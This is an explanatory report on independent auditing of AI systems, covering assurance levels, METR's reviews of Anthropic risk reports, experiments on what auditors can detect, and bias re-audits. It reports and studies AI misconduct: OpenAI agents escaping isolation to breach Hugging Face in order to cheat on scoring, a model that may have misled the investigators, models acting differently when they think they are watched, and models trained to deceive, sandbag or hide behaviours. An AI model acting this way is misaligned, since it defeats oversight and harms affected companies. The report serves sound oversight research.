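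OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside assessors. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testing but typically didn't name the testers, so outsiders couldn't ask them what they had done. Meta, Mistral and xAI used outside assessors less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before their release.

They relied on their own experience where they found no published evidence. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These staff know the confidential side of this work well, but their employers would benefit from more demand for it.

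### Four levels of assurance

An assessor can report finding no serious problem after a ten-day test or after a year inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to help readers tell such reports apart. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of several versions, the model's written reasoning, some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice |
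| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access, safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
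| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first level, the auditor largely believes what the company says about itself. The auditor could reasonably conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model being examined is the one the company released.

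Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the first level, and counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach it. As far as they knew, even the deepest assessments by non-profits had relied only on tests through the developer's interface, a limited set of internal documents, the model's reasoning, one staff interview, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and private assurances from the company. This is enough to expose an obvious gap in a safety argument, but an auditor could correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled without learning about a riskier model the company uses internally. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began with such a model.

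The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes the third and fourth levels as unachievable at the time of writing.

### What system cards disclosed in 2026

Developers usually report outside tests in a "system card", a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It acknowledges that the company ran most of the tests itself, but names METR as an outside tester of the model's ability to do AI research. It also has sections on outside testing of cyber safeguards and of resistance to "prompt injection", the use of text in a web page or file to hijack the model.

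The terms of METR's test are unusually clear. METR had ten business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface and could see the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). It also received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed one employee. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR relied primarily on Anthropic's information and supplemented it with its own tests, so the assessment was still close to the first assurance level.

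The next test had similar terms. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on one test and on what Anthropic had told it. METR wrote these observations about an early version of the model on 23 September, and they became public almost seven weeks later, on 9 November.

Other disclosures give less detail. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that "external testing" supported the company's conclusion about AI research but doesn't name the testers. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added a note crediting CAIS with contributing to one of the chemical and biological evaluations. Researchers who use system cards to count outside assessments will miss some contributors.

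Outside assessments rarely cover discrimination. According to Brundage and colleagues, assessors who get non-public information concentrate on biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception risks. The four risk categories that Brundage and colleagues propose for future audits don't include discrimination by name either, though a biased system might count as "unintended behaviour". Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 covers its own tests for bias, including political even-handedness, a standard bias benchmark and election integrity, but it has no section on outside testing in this area, although it has one for cyber safeguards. An employer who wants to know whether a frontier model ranks CVs fairly will probably have to test it or look for a study done without the developer's invitation.

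### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might sabotage human efforts on their own initiative. They concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic treated the report as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose. The company released two reviews alongside it, one by its own staff and one by METR.

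Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment. Because METR had read both versions, it could also tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, which readers of only the published text could not judge.

The two organisations have repeated the exercise. METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the later version "generally clearly represented" but called for more analysis in places. METR (2026) then published an original and an updated review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic was revising its reports while METR reviewed them, so METR's criticism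 could improve the final text. Readers can follow some of this process because METR published both versions of its reviews and listed the differences.

METR disagreed with Anthropic more openly about the August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

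METR had also seen a private version of this report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but without METR's access nobody outside Anthropic could have known how close the figure was to two.

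The review was part of a much longer assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees to the work, which they did at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

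This assessment had some features of the second assurance level, including its length and use of internal data. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much is missing but can't check most of the reasoning.

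### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models were working as agents, which can use tools and act on their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.

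OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to study the models' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this the only external investigation, though OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The paper adds that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law.

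Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions that they and OpenAI agreed on:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

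OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

Because of these exclusions, the investigation didn't cover whether staff made a reasonable decision when they responded to an alert, which is an obvious question for an outside investigator. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised the alert about related activity on 27 June, and that staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

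The researchers first spent two days at OpenAI. They raised doubts about whether the data were complete, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the first two visits they had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a broader set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. To check for themselves whether OpenAI had handed over nearly everything, they drew 100 random messages that agents had sent each other and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had records for the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

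They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

Wijk and colleagues report several limits to their work. They could not question the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the agents, though OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. There was far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. It also made mistakes that they took some time to notice.

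The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. That is within the cost range that Brundage and colleagues give for an entire first-level audit, so an assessor without the company's help might not have been able to afford the analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and general terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30, while the private report contained over 100. The researchers also edited structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stand by their conclusions and say they have noted any other important redactions.

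In a footnote, they explain that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. These concerns influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. Few auditors admit this so plainly. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher, but the footnote shows that the pressure existed even without a fee.

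### Embedded evaluators or independent outsiders

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies on a permanent enough basis to verify a slowdown in development. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and a right to publish. Anthropic could redact sensitive security information, legally privileged material and trade secrets, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

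Three of the assignments that METR staff took on in 2026 show how much the terms of such work can vary.

| | Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Hugging Face investigation | Assessment of Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ten business days of model access | Six days on site | 11 weeks |
| Staff the assessors interviewed | One | Nine | About 15 |
| Access to the main model | Through a programming interface | None | No unrestricted access to unreleased models |
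| Company's control over the text | Could edit it, subject to METR's approval | Could redact non-public information | Could redact non-public information |

The argument for embedding is that some questions can't be answered from outside. For example, nobody could have used a public chatbot to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. The Hugging Face researchers' experience partly supports him, because conversations with staff helped them understand how OpenAI had put the data together.

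But Chiodo opposes Amodei's version of the idea. He argues that auditors with a desk and a badge would go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who had almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects redactions to depend on politics and commerce, regardless of the stated rules. METR's footnote suggests that an assessor can feel some of this pressure after only six days on site.

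Outsiders with less access can choose their own questions, and many can examine the same model and check one another's results. They may also see more typical behaviour. In August, researchers at Transluce reported that models behaved differently depending on who they thought the user was. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the user worked at an AI company. Chiodo concludes that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that random samples of conversations are enough, because such samples don't help auditors anticipate new problems.

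Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as a spectrum, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many independent auditors with little. The best arrangement depends on what the auditor wants to find out. In their experiments, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more for measuring fairness than access to the model's internals, but that access was decisive for detecting manipulated answers. An auditor testing a released model for racial bias therefore has little reason to accept the risks of embedding, but embedding is the only good way to learn what a company does with its unreleased models.

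Technology may eventually ease the trade-off. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used secure hardware to protect both the company's model and the institute's tests. This method could let an auditor examine a model closely without working in the company's offices, but so far it has worked only on small models that the company doesn't offer to customers.

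## Controlled experiments on what an auditor can detect

If auditors clear 90 of 100 real hiring tools, nobody can tell how many of those 90 are biased. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss faults by building models with known faults, giving them to an auditor and counting the misses. They can also repeat an audit many times and change only one thing, such as whether the auditor sees the model's internals.

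### Access, queries and computing power

Debates about auditors' powers mostly concern access to the model. Goyal and colleagues compared the value of access with that of two other resources: the number of queries an auditor can make and the computing power to analyse the answers. They used a neural network, which they call a probe, as the auditor. They gave it the information an auditor would have, trained it on examples for which they knew the truth, and then tested it on new cases. They ran every combination of the three resources 64 times, with different data and random starting points.

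The probe's access increased in steps, from the model's answer alone to the score or probabilities behind it, and then to the hidden layers, which are the intermediate calculations between input and output. Computing power was measured by the probe's size in parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns.

| | Fairness gap | Lies | Manipulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 1,500 small classifiers |
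| Queries | 4 to 100 per estimate | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1 to 1,400 per model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 | 500 to 100,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | The first hidden layer | Access |

### Estimating a fairness gap

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision:

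gap = |P(favourable decision, given group A) − P(favourable decision, given group B)|

If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The impact ratio used in New York's bias audits would be the women's rate divided by the men's, which is 0.75. Approval rates of 6% and 4.5% would also give a ratio of 0.75, but a gap of only 1.5 points.

Each of the 1,650 classifiers gave a yes-or-no answer based on five inputs, one of which was the person's group. During training, Goyal and colleagues rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so the gap between groups varied widely from one classifier to another. They trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

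Access to the internals reduced the probe's average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries.

This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. An auditor can measure it from the answers alone, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them, as it is when auditors send matched CVs to a hiring tool. A company that won't reveal its model's internals could therefore allow a fairness auditor more queries instead, without weakening the audit much.

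### Detecting lies by language models

For the next task, the language models received hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple facts. When instructed to deceive, for example, Llama claimed that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. The probe received the user's question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to classify whether the reply was a lie.

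The researchers scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The table shows averages over the four language models for the largest probe.

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the probabilities of the words | 0.73 | 0.90 |
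| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Detection was slightly better with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Deeper layers added little, so an auditor looking for this kind of lie could ask for access to one layer instead of the whole model. Making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035.

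The benefit of access varied between models. With a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, the text alone gave a score of 0.91 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral. A regulator who set access rules after testing only Gemma might give Mistral's auditors too little access.

These scores also depended on the probe having been trained on the same kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested it on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Extra access sometimes lowered the score. When Llama lied by choosing a wrong multiple-choice answer, the score was 0.57 with word probabilities but 0.49, about the same as guessing, with all the layers. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned details specific to the lies in its training data.

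### Detecting manipulated answers

In the remaining task, the probe had to detect when a dishonest developer had swapped the model's output. For example, if an auditor asked a lending model about one applicant, the developer might secretly return the model's output for a similar applicant who gets the opposite decision.

When the probe had access to only the yes-or-no answer, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With full access, the average was only about 0.69, although that average includes audits with a single query. Results improved up to about 100 queries per model and then levelled off.

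The access an auditor needs also depends on how skillfully the developer chooses a substitute. In the main version of the test, the developer chose an applicant about whom the model was similarly confident. In an easier version, the developer used the most similar applicant with the opposite decision. Such applicants tend to be borderline cases with unusual scores, so the auditor could detect the substitution almost perfectly from the score alone.

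In both versions the developer handed over genuine internals, but for the wrong applicant. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might also forge the internals, which would be harder but would take a more capable auditor to detect. White-box access is therefore less useful if the auditor can't verify that it is examining the real model.

### How a system can look fair only to its auditor

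Researchers call it "fairwashing" when an auditee makes its system look fair under audit without making it fair for users. A company that supplies its own records can do this by selecting a sample in which both groups do equally well. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) cites earlier work in which such samples looked fair yet stayed close to the biased data they came from, and examines how well statistical tests can detect the selection. Such selection is a practical concern in New York, where auditors depend on records from employers and vendors.

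A company can also show the auditor a different system from the one it shows users. Online platforms sometimes provide auditors with a dedicated interface, where a dishonest platform could give fairer answers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, argue that an auditor with no other source of information can't detect this with any number of queries, because the auditor learns only how the interface behaves.

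In one example, a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year had an impact ratio for women of 0.24, far below the usual threshold of 0.8. The model passed after 32% of its negative predictions for women were changed to positive ones on the auditor's interface.

Their remedy is to compare the interface with a source the platform can't tailor to the auditor, such as the pages ordinary users see. The two sources need not match perfectly. In the simulation, the data from the users' side did not include sex, so the auditor inferred it from French first names, with 94.2% accuracy. The auditor then checked whether the two sources disagreed more often than errors in this inference would explain. Using 127 of 750 queries for cross-checking, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest platform. Using about 340 detected it every time but left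 fewer queries for measuring bias.

This method fails if the platform also recognises the auditor on the public site, or if the platform supplies the figures for how accurate the guesses are. But it gives uninvited testing a clear role in official audits, since the simulated accounts that researchers use to study TikTok could serve as the second source.

An auditor can also compare a platform's answers with independent data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) gives the auditor a private set of cases with known correct answers. If a model suddenly makes too many mistakes on these cases, the platform may have altered the model's answers to look fair. The set must stay private because a platform that knows what the auditor expects can produce answers that are both fair and plausible.

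In tests on census data and photographs of celebrities, a platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the auditor had up to 5,000 cases, the amount a platform could hide fell towards zero in one of four set-ups, which involved recognising smiles. Some concealment remained possible in the other three. Recognising a smile is easy, so models make few mistakes and altered answers stand out. Models make more mistakes when predicting who has a job, and a dishonest platform can hide its changes among them.

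The experiment deliberately put the auditor at a disadvantage, because the platform could recognise every audit query and saw them all before answering. Real platforms may not be able to do this, but they often know an audit is coming, and the methods for altering the answers are ordinary bias-correction techniques applied only to the auditor's cases.

During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found that TikTok's official research interface and its public one returned different data. Software faults can also cause such differences, so this doesn't prove that TikTok intended to deceive anyone. The researchers could detect the difference only because they had both sources.

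### Faults that tests rarely trigger

A system can also pass an audit and fail in use even if nobody swaps the model. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses models that behave badly only in conditions that are rare in tests but common in use. One of its examples is a self-driving car that developers test mostly in dry weather and then sell to someone who lives where it snows.

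If a share ε of test cases triggers the fault, the chance of meeting it at least once in m random tests is:

1 − (1 − ε)^m

If one test drive in 1,000 involves snow, an auditor has about a 10% chance of encountering snow in 100 drives and a 63% chance in 1,000. The auditor would need about 3,000 drives for a 95% chance.

Srivastava also proves a minimum for how wrong the auditor's estimate of risk can be. Let δ be the share of real use that triggers the fault and L the extra harm when it does, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the average error is at least:

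(δ × L ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the car's owner drives in snow half the time, and the auditor doesn't know whether the car always fails in snow or never does. After 100 random drives, the auditor's estimate of the failure rate would still be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average in the worse of the two cases.

But an auditor who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. For auditors who choose their own queries, the proof shows only that a small error is unavoidable, unless the operator has secret information, such as a cryptographic key that activates the bad behaviour. The most pessimistic result therefore concerns deliberate sabotage and is less relevant to an ordinary hiring tool with an undiscovered bias.

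The paper also shows that an auditor who looks inside the model can solve the problem if they can read the hidden trigger accurately enough. The comparison favours white-box auditors because they may also use examples of real journeys, which the black-box auditors don't have. Such examples would help a black-box auditor too. If half of real journeys involved snow, ten chosen at random would include at least one with snow more than 99.9% of the time. An auditor who can't see a model's internals should therefore at least ask for records of how people use it.

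### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Outside audits of leading AI systems mostly used black-box access in January 2024, when Casper and colleagues argued against relying on it. Google had told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

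They pointed out that black-box tests can't rule out failures without further assumptions about the model, and argued that access to internals made the search for failures more efficient. Attackers had developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on models with public weights, then tried them on the closed models.

A model's internals could also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor might worry that a chatbot changes its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal representations would be stronger evidence against this fault than any number of neutral answers.

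This was a review of existing techniques, so it could not measure how much more often an auditor with white-box access would find the same fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later that year, did not settle when an auditor needs more than black-box access. Sarah Cen co-wrote both that paper and the one reporting the November 2026 experiments. The experiments support Casper and colleagues' claims about manipulation and familiar lies, but provide little support for their claims about fairness.

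*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument on larger models with more varied faults. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

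| Tools the AI auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus varied passages for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus the model's predictions of what a user would write | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus varied opening words that the model had to continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

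The three best tools were black-box and used another AI model to generate many different prompts. White-box tools helped with some of the models that were easier to audit, but often reduced success on the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the agent ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into the right guess.

This is evidence that more access doesn't always produce a better audit, but it doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. An auditor with white-box access can also use black-box tools, and a more capable agent might have made better use of the model's internals. The experiment also left out two of the forms of access they considered valuable: fine-tuning the model and reading its training data. The best black-box tools required more control than an ordinary chat user has, so a company could restrict those tools without formally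 ending black-box access.

In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which Goyal and colleagues summarise, teams searched for a language model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while the team restricted to the model's programming interface did not. This supports giving auditors deeper access, but the result alone can't show whether the weights or the data mattered, because the successful team had both.

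Even skilled auditors with deeper access can still fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one group of researchers built some models to perform below their ability on tests, and others that were harmless but behaved oddly. A second group, acting as auditors, had 160 person-hours to tell them apart, and then another 80 in which they could also retrain the models. The auditors misjudged most of the models in both rounds. Retraining was the most useful method, but it also improved some of the harmless models, which made them look as if they had been built to underperform. The study had only one team of auditors and a few models built to fool them, so its results can't give a general failure rate.

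### From simulated auditors to real ones

The exact figures from these experiments would probably not hold in a real audit. Goyal and colleagues' small classifiers had five inputs and were trained on artificial data, while a hiring tool may process a whole CV. Their probe was also trained on examples with known answers, but an auditor of a bank's lending model has no collection of 1,155 similar models with known fairness gaps. The probe also cannot interview an engineer, notice a missing document or change the audit plan halfway through.

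These simplifications can make an auditor look better or worse than it would be in practice. Another method might achieve more with the same resources, so the probe's results are a minimum for what an auditor could achieve. But some of the published charts show the best of 64 runs, and a real auditor usually gets only one. Measuring computing power by the size of the probe also leaves out the computing power needed to run a large model, which was a major expense in the Hugging Face investigation.

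Some conclusions hold for models of any size. Because a fairness gap is a pattern in a system's decisions, an auditor who can collect enough genuine decisions can measure it without the model's internals, but may need the internals to explain it. An auditor whose only evidence comes through a channel the company controls needs another source before vouching for what users experience. This also applies to white-box audits, because a company could hand over the internals of a model it doesn't use.

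The poor results on unfamiliar lies are also a concern for real audits because an auditor rarely knows what form a fault will take. A detector that scores 0.99 on its developer's examples may be nearly useless against a different kind of deception. Audit firms could measure this weakness by testing their methods on models with planted faults that their staff have not seen, and they could publish how many they find. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, so firms that audit language models could start with those.

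## Before-and-after studies of bias in audited systems

The best-known study of whether bias falls after an audit retested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and compared it with similar software that the first audit had left out. A series of official reviews also examined bias in housing adverts on Facebook under a court order. Measured bias fell in both cases, but there is much weaker evidence of improvement on tasks the auditors hadn't tested or in adverts the order didn't cover.

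### Gender Shades and its re-audit

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Some common test sets contained as few as 5% darker-skinned people, so the researchers built their own set from photographs of members of parliament, of whom 46% had darker skin and 45% were women. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that no program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but two of the three misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women.

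The researchers sent the paper to the companies in December 2017 with the company names removed. They published the names in February 2018, and *The New York Times* covered the results. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Program | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
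|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% | Not tested | 6.6% |

In 2018 every program still made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. But the gap between the two groups had shrunk by half at IBM and by about nine-tenths at the other two audited companies. The overall error rate fell too, so the gap did not shrink because the programs got worse for other people.

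There is good evidence that the audit contributed to these improvements. IBM released a new version in 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii in about 190. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Performance also improved most for the group the audit had highlighted.

### What Amazon and Kairos add to the comparison

The 2018 results for Amazon and Kairos help to rule out the possibility that all face-analysis software became fairer that year. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were close to those of the audited companies in 2017. But nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's software in 2017, so Raji and Buolamwini could not calculate how much it had improved without being audited.

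The audited companies probably improved more than Amazon and Kairos. IBM improved least of the three audited companies, and its error rate for darker-skinned women still fell by 17.7 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos are unlikely to have improved as much, because Amazon would have had to start at 49%, about the error rate of random guessing, and Kairos at 40%, worse than any program in the 2017 test.

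The comparison with Amazon and Kairos doesn't isolate the effect of being named in an audit. The researchers chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had already responded publicly to Gender Shades, so they weren't a random sample of unaudited companies. Kairos had also said it wanted to fix the bias in its system. If its engineers had begun work by August 2018, the comparison understates the audit's effect across the industry.

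### Whether companies improved the product or fitted the test

Buolamwini and Gebru had not given the photographs to any company by the time of the re-audit, which made it harder for companies to fit their software to the test. But their paper contained enough information to rebuild the set, and IBM tested its new version on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the re-audit found 17%. The rates differed largely because IBM counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. A customer who uses every answer would see results closer to the re-audit's, which is a good reason to have outsiders repeat the test.

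*Saving Face* (2020) provides stronger evidence because it tested several companies' programs on a second set of photographs, which showed celebrities. The gap in gender classification between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered. Microsoft's improvement carried over to the new faces. Amazon's gap had been 31 points in 2018, when it first appeared in a published audit. Its two figures aren't strictly comparable because the photographs were different, but Clarifai's large gap suggests that the celebrity pictures weren't simply too easy to reveal one.

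The improvement did not clearly carry over to other tasks. *Saving Face* found that Amazon and Microsoft had smaller gaps in gender classification, on which they had been publicly audited, than in the other tasks it examined. It suggests that outside audits may give companies an incentive to fix only what the auditors measure.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested a more consequential task, face recognition. Many of the 189 algorithms it examined check whether two photographs show the same person, as a border gate or a phone does. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Black women often had the highest rate. The results show that large gaps persisted in face recognition after Gender Shades, the best-known audit of face-analysis software. But because the test covered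 the industry, it can't show whether the companies in that audit had improved at matching faces.

### Housing adverts on Facebook before the settlement

Advertisers on Facebook choose who may see an advert, and Facebook's software then decides which of those people see it. Journalists and academics found that the software could skew the audience by race and sex even when the advertiser had not asked for this. Some advertisers ProPublica interviewed were surprised to learn that they could not reach a diverse audience even if they tried.

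Academics developed a test with paired adverts to separate Facebook's choices from the advertiser's. In a typical version, the researcher buys two adverts for different jobs at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Both compete against the same rival advertisers, so if one reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the likely cause is the platform's prediction of who will respond.

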